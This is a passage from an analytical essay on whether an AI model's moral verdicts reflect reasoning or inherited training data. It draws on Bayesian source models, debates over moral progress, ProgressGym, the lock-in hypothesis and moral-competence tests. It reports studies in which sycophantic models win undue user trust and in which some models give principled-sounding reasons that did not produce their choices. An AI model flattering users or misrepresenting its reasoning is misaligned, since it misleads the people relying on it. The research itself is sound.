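Philosophers use a closely related calculation for human testimony. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a source is either perfectly reliable or no better than a coin toss. The model gives the same ratio with r equal to 1, which simplifies to q/b. With b at 0.5, a claim that the hearer thinks 90 per cent likely has a ratio of 1.8, and one that he thinks 10 per cent likely has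 a ratio of 0.2. A stranger who announces that the Earth is flat therefore loses most of his credibility. In a rival model by Olsson and Angere, reliability can fall until a source is always wrong, so a hearer can treat a source's claim as evidence for the opposite.

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau says one limitation of Bovens and Hartmann's model is that it treats unreliable sources as random. The quantity b has the same limitation, because it stays the same whether or not the view is true. Training text isn't random, and people who thought hard about ethics wrote some of it. Suppose a model that repeats its training would state a view 80 per cent of the time if the view is correct and 20 per cent of the time if it is mistaken. Repetition would then find the truth as often as reasoning does when r is 0.8. The ratio would be 1 for every value of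 q, so the direction of a departure would give no evidence of whether the model reasoned, although a verdict on meat repeated from training would still be good evidence about the ethics of meat.

People judge sources by how plausible their claims are. Collins and colleagues asked 131 people to rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10, both before and after hearing the source make a claim. For example, a nurse or a drug addict might recommend drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough, or taking valium. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.12. In a replication with 79 people, expected claims had much the same effect, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive.

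Something similar happens with AI. Participants in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) rated models that shared their opinions as more competent and trustworthy. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), more liberal answers won the most approval from liberals and more conservative answers won the most from conservatives, and approval of an answer was closely correlated with trust in the AI. Neither result shows that participants were using Bayes' rule, since people may simply like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users had more trust in both the capability and the morality of a sycophantic model. But if a model would have agreed with anybody, its agreement is no evidence that it is capable or moral.

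Judging sources in this way may not help much even when people do it carefully. Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of agents trying to find out whether a claim was true. Some agents raised or lowered their trust in a source according to how well its reports fitted what they already believed. Others always assumed that every source was right 66 per cent of the time. Both kinds were about equally accurate, but groups that adjusted their trust split more often into agents almost certain that the claim was true and agents almost certain that it was false. Communication between agents contributed far more to such splits, but adjusting trust produced some even among agents that didn't communicate. None of the agents had any goal except accuracy.

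According to *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* (Merdes, 2018), the strategy can beat a fixed guess about reliability if the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough, but it fails systematically under less favorable conditions. For models A and B, that background knowledge is the observer's opinion about meat and abortion, and a vegetarian and a meat-eater will each think their own opinion is accurate enough.

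On factual questions, feedback can correct a bad starting opinion. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) found that people were at first biased in how they received information from partisan sources, but that with external feedback they learned to trust credible sources from either party. The maker of a pregnancy test gets such feedback within months. No similar feedback shows whether early abortion is wrong, so an observer who starts with a mistaken opinion about it may go on trusting the wrong models indefinitely.

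### When a prior opinion becomes dogmatic

Marking down a model because one dislikes its verdict can look dogmatic. Thomas Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* discusses an extreme form of dogmatism, drawn from a puzzle by Saul Kripke. The dogmatist reasons that if a belief is justified, any evidence against it must be misleading and may as well be ignored. A person sure that embryos don't count morally could then dismiss all of model B's output about them without reading it. The usual answer, which Kelly credits to Gilbert Harman, is that new evidence can undermine the justification for the old belief, and with it the justification for calling the evidence misleading.

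By contrast, if an observer who follows Bayes' rule puts q at 0.1 (with r at 0.8 and b at 0.5 again) and hears B's verdict, his confidence that B reasoned drops from 0.50 to 0.34. Even so, his confidence that early abortion is wrong rises from 0.10 to 0.17.

Kelly's main objection to the dogmatist is that his conclusions depend on the order in which he receives the evidence. The same fault can appear in a milder form. Suppose model C's verdict that gambling is wrong raises an undecided observer's confidence in that claim to 0.65. Model D, which he trusted equally at the start, then gives the opposite verdict. By Bayes' rule, his confidence should return to exactly 0.50. But suppose he first lowers his estimate of the chance that D reasoned to 0.45, because D contradicts what he now believes, and then uses that lower figure to weigh D's verdict. He ends with 0.52 confidence that gambling is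 wrong. If he had received D's verdict first, he would have ended with 0.52 confidence that gambling is fine. His mistake is to count the same disagreement twice, and these small errors could add up over many verdicts.

In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper, participants read mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters murder and then disagreed more than before. The psychologists saw nothing wrong with giving more credence to studies that fit a belief, provided the belief was no stronger than the original evidence supported. Kelly replies that discounting contrary studies in this way still makes the conclusion depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. His objection doesn't seem to count against q as Bayes' rule uses it, because the order then makes no difference.

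The psychologists' condition is still a good one for q itself: an observer should set q no further from 0.5 than their reasons justify. A survey can't supply the value. If 70 per cent of the public accept early abortion, it doesn't follow that q for B's verdict is 0.3. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, argues against letting the distribution of opinion alone decide what it is rational to believe. Even observers who set q responsibly may not converge. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that two ideally rational agents can move further apart on the same evidence, even if they keep receiving it indefinitely.

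Kelly also describes a legitimate way for a prior opinion to affect judgment. He imagines that Cebes, a character in Plato, doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. If Cebes rejects the argument merely because he rejects its conclusion, he is being dogmatic. If his doubt leads him to examine the argument more closely and he finds a real equivocation, his objection is as legitimate as anyone else's. Similarly, a supporter of abortion rights might notice that B's argument uses "human being" first for a living organism and then for a person with rights, which is a flaw whatever the reader thinks about abortion.

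But the observer may not read A's argument for vegetarianism as closely. Kelly notes that people also look harder for alternative explanations when a result is unwelcome, and that how well evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person has thought of. An observer who dislikes B's verdict will soon think of alternatives, such as religious websites in the training data or a user who hinted at the answer. If he likes A's verdict, he may think of only one explanation, that A reasoned. Kelly doesn't think the extra scrutiny is unreasonable in itself, since scientists also spend more effort on results their theories don't explain. But he holds that people who know about the tendency should be less confident of the beliefs it has probably strengthened. Here that would include the observer's belief that A reasoned and B did not.

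## Whether the course of past moral change can serve as the standard

An observer who doesn't want to rely on their own opinion about meat could turn to history. Over the past few centuries people have outlawed slavery, given women the vote and stopped burning cats alive for entertainment. Model A's verdict seems to continue this pattern, so the observer calls it progress. The observer would then use history to estimate q, the probability that the departing view is correct, and vegetarians and meat-eaters could both accept the estimate.

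Past moral change can serve as the standard only if moral opinion has moved in a consistent direction, the movement has been for the better, and condemning meat-eating would continue it. Historians can investigate whether opinion has moved in a consistent direction, but their methods can't show that the movement was for the better. Whether condemning meat-eating would continue the movement depends on how someone describes its direction.

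### How drift can look like progress

In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky (2008) discusses a dialogue he had written between two characters, Obert and Subhan. Obert argues for moral progress by pointing to free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan answers that if people measure progress only by how far the past differs from the present, they will see progress even in a random walk, a series of steps in random directions.

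Even random changes in moral opinion would look like progress to someone who grades the past by its closeness to the present. Suppose a society's opinion on some question moves one unit at a time, up or down with equal probability. After n steps, the square of the distance from the start is n on average, because each step contributes 1 and the products of different steps average out to zero. The typical distance is therefore the square root of n. A hundred steps ago, opinion was typically 10 units from where it is today. Twenty-five steps ago it was typically 5 units away, and one step ago it was 1 unit away. Grading by closeness to the present would count this as a long improvement and give today's opinion a perfect score, because today's opinion is the standard.

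People at any other point on the random walk would see the same improvement in their own past, even if their opinion had drifted toward approving of slavery. Yudkowsky jokes that someone who extrapolated such a chart would conclude that "the future will be even less different from the present than the present." The next step is as likely to undo the last one as to continue it, so the pattern gives no reason to expect that a model one step "ahead" is actually ahead.

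He doesn't think people must regard themselves as the high point of morality. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, for instance, and can easily imagine a future civilization that counts them as people and condemns ours. But imagining better descendants doesn't show that past changes were improvements.

Yudkowsky also objects to defining progress as more of whatever has been increasing. If progress means that people help one another more, the best possible world is one in which everybody helps everybody all the time. He quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who compared such a life to ants following each other around in a circle. A trend toward giving moral weight to more kinds of beings has the same problem. Extended far enough, it would give moral weight to bacteria, and the trend alone gives no basis for deciding where to stop.

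### Telling drift from direction

A reader of *Whither Moral Progress?* proposed testing whether moral change has a direction by following moral judgments that have changed, each from as early a date as possible, and counting how often each one flipped. A random walk should flip more often than a process with a direction. The reader wanted early starting dates because a recent change may not have had time to reverse.

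Counting flips is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random walk rarely crosses back over its starting point. A walk of 100 steps changes direction about fifty times but crosses its starting point only three or four times on average, and about 16 per cent of such walks never cross it. If "flip" means that a society's verdict went from approval to disapproval and back, a value that drifted aimlessly for centuries may well never have flipped. Smaller reversals are more informative but much harder to find in old documents.

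Comparing societies helps more. If ten societies had no contact and each was equally likely to move in either direction on a question, the probability that all ten would move the same way is 1 in 512. If nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement is no more surprising than a single society's movement.

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) outlines a test that uses both ideas. He imagines 26 values, A to Z, on which a culture can score from −1 to +1. One society might score +0.8 on racial egalitarianism, while another that thinks people should favour their own race might score −0.3. He then contrasts the Random Walk Theory, on which the scores shift randomly over time and there is no real moral progress, with the Arc of History Theory, on which cultures tend to change for the better, slowly and with setbacks.

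Suppose the morally correct score for value A is +0.8. If the Arc of History Theory is true, cultures near +0.8 should stay near it or soon return, and a culture that starts at −0.6 should approach it unevenly, perhaps through −0.4, −0.1, −0.2 and +0.2. Schwitzgebel calls these two patterns magnetic values and directional trends. If the Random Walk Theory is true, neither pattern should appear. No score should be hard to leave. A trend might last for decades or centuries within one culture, but it should be temporary, and trends should run in opposite directions in different cultures.

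To find out, researchers would survey moral values across many cultures and over several centuries or, ideally, millennia, and then look for magnetism and direction. They would ask, for example, whether norms of sexual purity come and go or have relaxed nearly everywhere, and whether societies that come to value democracy keep valuing it. Schwitzgebel says such a survey would be difficult to do well, and he offers only an outline.

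Most of this test needs no moral premise. The correct score of +0.8 appears in the explanation but not in the procedure, since researchers can see that cultures cluster around a value without knowing whether it is good. Researchers could also find that strict sexual purity is magnetic and that democracy isn't. The test is close to a direction-neutral way of separating drift from direction, although someone still has to choose the 26 values and decide, for example, whether abortion laws count under protection of the weak or under women's freedom.

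Concluding that a magnetic value is correct requires a moral premise. A value might attract cultures because the societies that hold it grow rich, or because they conquer their neighbours. A theory on which history bends toward injustice would also predict magnets and trends. Schwitzgebel's two theories leave that possibility out, so evidence against the random walk isn't by itself evidence for the arc. A random walk also wouldn't show that there are no moral truths, because people might be bad at finding them.

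### Huemer's argument from worldwide agreement

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that societies around the world have moved toward liberal values, and that the best explanation is that these values are objectively correct. He defines liberalism as recognizing the moral equality of persons, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence.

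He cites the fall in the European murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. He also notes that every country has made slavery illegal, most of them within the last two hundred years. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when he wrote. Past societies admired conquerors enough to call them "the Great", while people today would more likely call them criminals.

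Huemer gives three reasons for denying that past moral change is a random walk. The changes fit a single coherent outlook, they have gone the same way for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. He lists nine issues, from war and torture to women's suffrage. If views on each had drifted independently, with an even chance of ending up liberal, the probability of all nine doing so would have been 1 in 512.

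He also rejects biological and cultural explanations. Genes can't have changed fast enough, since American racial segregation lost its respectability within a few decades. A gene that makes people liberal once they are rich and secure would not explain the change either, because the aristocrats of the past were rich and secure and oppressed everyone else. Children now learn from their culture that slavery is wrong, but that doesn't explain why so many cultures began to teach it. If each reform had a separate explanation, such as Lincoln freeing slaves partly to win a war, their shared direction would be a coincidence.

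Huemer's own explanation relies on reformers, who see moral errors slightly better than their contemporaries do but rarely get far from the norms they grew up with. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Reformers tend to argue well and to hold influential positions, so society moves a little toward their view. The next generation of reformers starts from there, which means society can progress without anyone seeing the whole truth at once.

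This mechanism would spread mistaken views just as well if they were popular among influential people. Huemer's example is a talented writer who favours tolerance of homosexuality and has more influence than a steel worker who opposes it. But in the early twentieth century, many professors and writers in Britain and the United States campaigned for eugenics, and some American states passed compulsory sterilization laws. Huemer's process leads toward the truth only if reformers are right more often than wrong, which is the disputed assumption about r.

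### Other ways to explain the agreement

Anti-realists can explain the same history without moral truth. Huemer's nine changes were not independent. Much of the slavery that abolitionists fought was racist, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism strengthened each other, and campaigners for women borrowed arguments from campaigners against racial oppression. Societies also copied and pressured each other. The American Revolution encouraged the French one, India's independence movement inspired others, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together in 1948. If the nine issues were really three groups that each changed together, the probability that all nine would end up liberal by chance rises from 1 in 512 to 1 in 8.

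Shared causes can explain more of the pattern. Many countries became richer, healthier and better educated over the same period, and all could learn from the Second World War. Societies that trade with one another and employ strangers for wages face similar problems of cooperation and may settle on similar rules because those rules work.

The timing of abolition fits such an account well. People had argued against slavery long before abolitionist campaigns succeeded. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that the campaigns succeeded once wage labour had given people a workable alternative. Slavery's injustice doesn't explain why it ended in the nineteenth century rather than earlier. The realist also has to explain Nazi Germany as a lapse into unusually severe bias, an explanation of very little use to a historian.

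A realist can reply that wealth and schooling helped people see existing moral truths, as telescopes helped them see Jupiter's moons. This is possible, but it gives up much of what made the argument attractive. If prosperous trading societies would have become liberal whether or not liberalism was true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and their becoming liberal is little evidence that liberalism is true. To raise the ratio, the realist needs separate grounds for thinking that education makes people better at ethics and not just more liberal. Astronomers had separate grounds for trusting telescopes, because they could test them on distant ships.

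The rival explanations weaken only the support that worldwide agreement was supposed to add to liberal values. They don't show that those values are mistaken. Someone may have excellent reasons to think slavery wrong that don't depend on how many countries have banned it. The rival explanations also make the future harder to predict. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that technology had so far pushed moral opinion in one direction but could push it in another, and that slavery might return if someone invented perfect mind control.

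### Choosing the trends

Huemer writes that it is difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved against liberalism. Drug policy may be one such issue. In 1850 people in Britain and the United States could buy opium in ordinary shops, whereas today nearly every government has agreed by treaty to ban its non-medical sale. This is a worldwide movement toward more coercion. A supporter of prohibition may say that the coercion isn't gratuitous, and an opponent may call the movement a mistake, but both answers depend on a view about drugs, not on the trend.

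Choosing examples afterwards makes it much easier to find a matching set. Suppose Schwitzgebel's 26 values all drifted independently and each had an even chance of ending up on the liberal side. The probability that nine values selected in advance would all end up there is 1 in 512. But the probability that at least nine of the 26 would end up there, enough for a historian to collect nine matching examples, is 96 per cent. Huemer chose important issues and probably did not search for convenient ones. Still, a list compiled afterwards, in a society that already admires the results, is much weaker evidence than a list fixed beforehand.

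How people describe a trend can also determine whether a moral change counts as progress. Ancient Greeks and Romans often abandoned unwanted newborns, and later societies came to treat this as murder. A defender of model B can describe a trend that starts with protecting newborns and extends to protecting embryos. A supporter of abortion rights can point to divorce, contraception and the vote as a trend toward women controlling their own lives. Both trends are based on real events, but model B's verdict continues the first and reverses the second.

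The record on animals is equally mixed. Many countries have passed laws against cruelty since the nineteenth century, and model A's verdict extends that trend. But the world's farms produce several times as much meat as they did in 1960, so A's verdict goes against the trend in what people do. An observer may be right to say that the laws reflect people's moral views and the growth in meat production reflects their weakness. But someone who already finds meat-eating acceptable could as easily say that people have worked out which treatment of animals is wrong and which isn't.

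Like Kitcher's ideal conversation, Huemer's principles don't decide between A and B, because they leave open whether a hen or an embryo is included. To show that liberalism is more than a random collection of opinions, Huemer contrasts it with an invented view, "schliberalism", which holds that fetuses have rights, that pleasure is good and that breaking promises is permissible. An opponent of abortion would say that the rights of fetuses belong in liberalism, under its commitments to equality and opposition to violence.

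Extending Huemer's account of abolition to meat leaves a similar gap. He explains abolition by combining two claims, that human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and that slavery is seriously unjust. Together they make it probable that people would eventually condemn slavery and end it. Hardly anyone disputes the claim about slavery, but the matching claim about meat, that raising animals for it is seriously unjust, is model A's verdict, which is the claim in dispute.

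### A benchmark that uses history as its guide

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes training language models to learn how human values have changed and to continue that change. The aim is to avoid "lock-in", in which models learn the moral errors of the present, repeat them to millions of users and so make them permanent.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022, nearly all of it in English. They used it to make 18 historical models, a small one and a large one for each of nine centuries. Each began as a copy of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and was then trained further on one century's writing. Their modern origin still shows in their answers. When asked about God and the king, the large thirteenth-century model replied that in many monarchies people often consider the king to be God's appointee, which sounds more like an encyclopedia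 entry than something a medieval subject would say.

The historical models stand in for the people of their time. Each answers thousands of moral questions, and its answers become a list of 19 numbers that describes its values. Developers can then try out a training method on three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, an AI model has to keep its values close to those of each century as the centuries pass.
- In PG-Predict, the AI model sees the preferences of the centuries up to a given point and has to come close to the values of later ones.
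- In PG-Coevolve, the AI model's answers also retrain the simulated humans, and the score depends on how close those humans come to the later centuries of real history.

All the scores are sums of cosine similarities, which measure how close two lists of numbers are to having the same proportions. A perfect match gives 1, and the maximum totals are 8 for following and 45 for each of the other tasks. Similarity can be high even when two societies have opposite priorities. If one society gives two values weights of 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.8, the similarity is still 0.8.

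For predicting and co-evolving, matches with later centuries count for more. The score is the sum, over all centuries, of the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one. If there were only three centuries and a model's similarities to them were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, from earliest to latest, it would score 0.9 three times, for a total of 2.7. The same similarities in reverse order would score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, for a total of 1.6. Qiu and colleagues call this total a measure of progress.

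They describe their approach as strictly value-neutral because it makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress. That is partly right, because the scoring rule doesn't mention slavery, animals or any other issue. But the rule does assume that later values are better. If someone fed in the nine centuries backwards, it would reward a model for approaching the values of the thirteenth century, and that would count as progress too. The score measures closeness to later values, and it would do so even if values had changed at random.

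The results give little support to extrapolation. Qiu and colleagues compared methods that keep retraining a model on current preferences with methods that project past changes forward along a straight line or a curve, using two common techniques for training on human preferences. With direct preference optimization, retraining on current preferences scored highest for prediction (31.7 out of 45), ahead of the straight line (31.3) and the curve (30.1). With reinforcement learning from human feedback, the curve scored highest (29.5), followed by the straight line (27.2) and retraining on current preferences (23.3), though some of those runs damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. The researchers call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

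The researchers also report that their historical models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. The models for all nine centuries gave similar answers on basic moral concerns. This could mean that basic morality has been stable, as the researchers suggest, or that Llama 3's modern values persisted in the models.

Qiu and colleagues' analysis of historical texts shows how extrapolating a trend can mislead. The prominence of religion in the writing peaks in the sixteenth century and drops sharply after the seventeenth, so someone extrapolating in 1600 would have expected the future to be more religious. They also recognise that projecting old values forward can't produce a new moral concept, although new concepts seem to have driven much of past progress. Yudkowsky raises much the same question about democracy, which somebody had to value before there was any trend toward it.

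### When models join the process

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the project's lead author, directly addresses the danger of lock-in. It studies a loop in which a language model learns opinions from its users and the users learn from the model. Each user treats the model as an independent source, although its opinion already includes the user's own. The user therefore counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident, the model learns that overconfidence, and the cycle repeats.

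In their mathematical version, a group of people and one model estimate an unknown quantity. Let h be the number of people, t the weight the model gives each person's opinion, and u the weight each person gives the model's. If h × t × u is below 1, the echo fades and the group's estimate settles on the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows and outweighs the honest evidence people keep receiving, so the group becomes confident of a false answer. With 100 people, this happens even if both weights are just over 0.1.

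The researchers also used a small OpenAI model to simulate 100 people and a shared authority they consulted on topics from an online debating forum. On one topic, opinions started in two camps and were clustered tightly around one position after 200 rounds. In records of real ChatGPT conversations, the variety of concepts in users' messages fell after new versions came out and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose over time.

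These are measurements of diversity, which can fall for good or bad reasons. Opinion about slavery varies much less than it did in 1800, and few people regret that. But the loop produces the same pattern that Schwitzgebel's survey would test for, a position that draws people in and is hard to leave, whether or not the position is true. If many people in different countries consult the same few models about meat or abortion, their later agreement with those models will be poor evidence that the models were morally ahead of them.

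## Tests of whether a model inherited a view from its training

The history of moral opinion can't show whether model A worked out that raising animals for meat is wrong or picked up the idea from vegetarians on the internet. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence by giving models unfamiliar cases and by searching or changing their training data. Their results are relevant to b, the probability that a model merely repeating its training would state the view.

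### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities named the main difficulty, the facsimile problem, in a February 2026 paper in *Nature*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model that has processed thousands of essays on euthanasia can produce another, which will contain premises and a conclusion whether or not the premises affected the verdict. The underlying reason, according to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), is that nothing in the design of language models guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer.

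Haas and colleagues therefore distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of considerations that matter morally. One of them, the philosopher Joshua May, explained the distinction this way to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site.

Their proposed tests are adversarial, which means that they try to make an imitation fail. Some use cases that a model is unlikely to have met before. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a trade-press report, describes one in which a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. The case looks like incest on the surface, so a model that condemns it as incest has probably responded to the family words in the question. (A model could also object for a better reason, such as the effect on the child, so a grader has to read the explanation as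 well as the verdict.)

*Moral evaluations*, a set of lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, turns a similar case into a matched pair. In one version, the father insists on having sex with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone involved knows and agrees. If a model gives both versions the same verdict, its judgment doesn't account for the deceit in the first.

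Other tests change the wording of a question or its details. Models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it asked for a short free answer or offered multiple choices. As UAB Reporter describes the proposal, evaluators should also vary the details, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

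The evaluator makes a moral assumption when deciding which details are relevant. Suppose a test replaces a pig in a story with a dog, or a hen with a human infant. A defender of model A would expect the verdict to stay much the same, at least when the pig becomes a dog, while someone who thinks species or custom matters would expect it to change. A test that replaces a six-week embryo with a newborn has the same problem for model B. These tests are direction-neutral for days of the week and surprise parties, but not for the questions where people most want to know whether a model reasoned.

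Some models have done badly on tests like these. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) found that several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the morally important features of novel scenarios. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the moral of a fable from a list that included tempting wrong answers. Because fables are widely reprinted, the researchers also altered the items to catch models that relied on having seen them. Even the best models rejected their own earlier answers in roughly 20 per cent of cases, depending on how the question was framed, and models built for reasoning did no better. Newer models may well have improved.

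Failing such a test is better evidence that a model is imitating than passing is that it is reasoning. A case stops being unfamiliar once people write about it, and the next model could be trained on news stories about the sperm donor. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* tries to get around this by questioning the argument a model gives. Argumentation theory sorts arguments into types, each with standard critical questions. If a model argues by analogy from human suffering to animal suffering, an examiner can ask whether the two are alike in the respect that matters. The paper argues that an imitation should break down when someone challenges its individual steps. But philosophers have published replies to most of the obvious challenges about meat and abortion, so a good enough imitation could include them.

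### Moral ventriloquism

A model might also have learned what moral reasoning sounds like and apply that style to any case. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People reason about punishment and self-interest at stages 1 and 2, about social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and about abstract principles such as universal rights at stages 5 and 6.

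Thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, responded to six well-known dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. The models received each dilemma in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. A language model acting as judge then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses. Three different judges produced similar average stages, from 5.35 to 5.47.

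The judges placed 86 per cent of the responses at stages 5 and 6, where the paper puts about 20 per cent of people. Another 10 per cent of the responses were at stage 4, compared with about half of people. Model size made only a small difference, and even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Asking for a moral philosopher's answer raised the average from 5.20 to 5.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. The averages for the six dilemmas also varied little, from 5.28 to 5.61.

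Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that better fitted stage 3 or 4, a mismatch Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling. It was strongest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, though for most models the reasons and choices broadly matched.

To explain these results, Kasat and colleagues propose "moral ventriloquism", the hypothesis that post-training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that such language normally reflects. Raters reward answers that mention dignity and rights, so models learn to mention them.

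The uniformly high scores are weak evidence for this. A human moral philosopher would probably also score 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas, and nobody would conclude that she wasn't thinking. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so two answers at stage 5 can recommend opposite actions. Stage scores therefore can't establish the researchers' claim that models give "logically indistinguishable" responses to different problems.

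Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that Kohlberg's top stages closely resemble what post-training rewards, so models may score high simply because the scoring and the training have the same target. They reply that Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model with less moral training, used fewer moral words and scored lower. But by their own figures it averaged 5.33, higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (5.00). The decoupling of reasons from choices is better evidence, since a reason that doesn't fit the choice probably didn't produce it. However, it appeared in only some of the models, and the researchers accept that confirming their hypothesis would take evidence about what happens inside a model.

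Treating a high stage as a sign of insight would also assume Kohlberg's ranking, which places universal principles above law and custom. Model B might score 5 if it cited the embryo's right to life, but 4 if it cited church teaching for the same verdict. Kasat and colleagues use the stages only as a measuring device and don't claim the higher ones are nearer the truth.

### Tracing views to the training data

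Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can compare them to see when a trait appeared. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examined 37 checkpoints from the early pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, a small model with openly available training data. It measured how similar the model's internal patterns for six kinds of moral concern were to one another. This pattern of similarities formed early and changed little afterwards. The result shows when the moral concepts formed but not when the model acquired any particular moral view, because a model could have separate patterns for care and loyalty without condemning anything.

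Alizadeh and colleagues elicited moral judgments from models that had only been pretrained, and conclude that such models have latent capacities for moral reasoning. Inheritance from the training text would also explain this result, because text by people who mostly agree that theft and cruelty are wrong contains plenty of coherent moral judgments for a model to absorb.

Changing the training data gives clearer evidence about causes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) gave four pretrained models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families different post-training. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

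The first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example answers. Fine-tuning a small Llama-3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, hardly changed that share but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Both versions started from the same pretrained model, so the examples caused the difference. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the new model probably inherited that tendency.

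The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. With a standard set of pairs, it usually changed the models' positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the two answers in a pair tend to express the same values, so the model learns little about values from them. When they made pairs with clearly opposed values, this stage did change the models' positions, in ways that depended on the training method. A developer who wants to know where model A's verdict came from would therefore need to check what the preference data contained, not just whether A went through preference optimization.

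Counting documents can show how common a position is in the training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three families of open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Most documents were not political, but among those that were, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. The largest ratio was in the supervised fine-tuning examples.

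The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements, each in 72 versions, and repeated each version 30 times. They compared the answers with the positions in the documents on eight issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was already present in most of the models before post-training. Ceron and colleagues write of a model's "stances" rather than its "bias" because people often take "bias" to mean something that needs correcting.

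A correlation of 0.88 fits inheritance very well but doesn't prove it, partly because it covers only eight issues. A model that reasoned its way to support for environmental protection would also match the documents if the people who wrote them had reasoned the same way. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared OLMo's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with two post-training datasets and found no significant correlation. However, only 15 of the cases had relevant documents in one dataset and 10 in the other, so the comparison could easily have missed a real connection.

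A third method starts from a model's answer and searches the training data for its sources. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace, a tool that finds matching phrases, to the moral answers of OLMo-2-32B. Most of the matching text came from pretraining, much of it from a single large web collection. Answers in languages other than English matched more text from later training stages. The paper warns that a match may show where a model learned to phrase moral explanations, not where it acquired the moral view. Pretraining data would also supply most matches in any case because there is so much more of it. The search can miss a source if the model paraphrases it.

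A stronger test would be to delete everything in the training data that could have supplied the view and train the model again. If a copy of model A trained without any text about the ethics of meat still condemned eating meat, repetition would be a poor explanation. But training a large model twice is expensive, and it's hard to say what to delete, since articles about kindness to dogs might be enough to supply the idea.

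### Models trained only on old text

Old books offer a rough substitute for deletion, since their authors hadn't read anything written later. The model talkie was trained only on text published before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Its description of 2026 includes steamships that link London and New York in ten days.

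Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, from English text of 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Liu made a classical Chinese model of just under a billion parameters from books that he selected as written before 1840 (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026). Developers train these models from scratch because telling a modern model to pretend that it lives in the past doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, *Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

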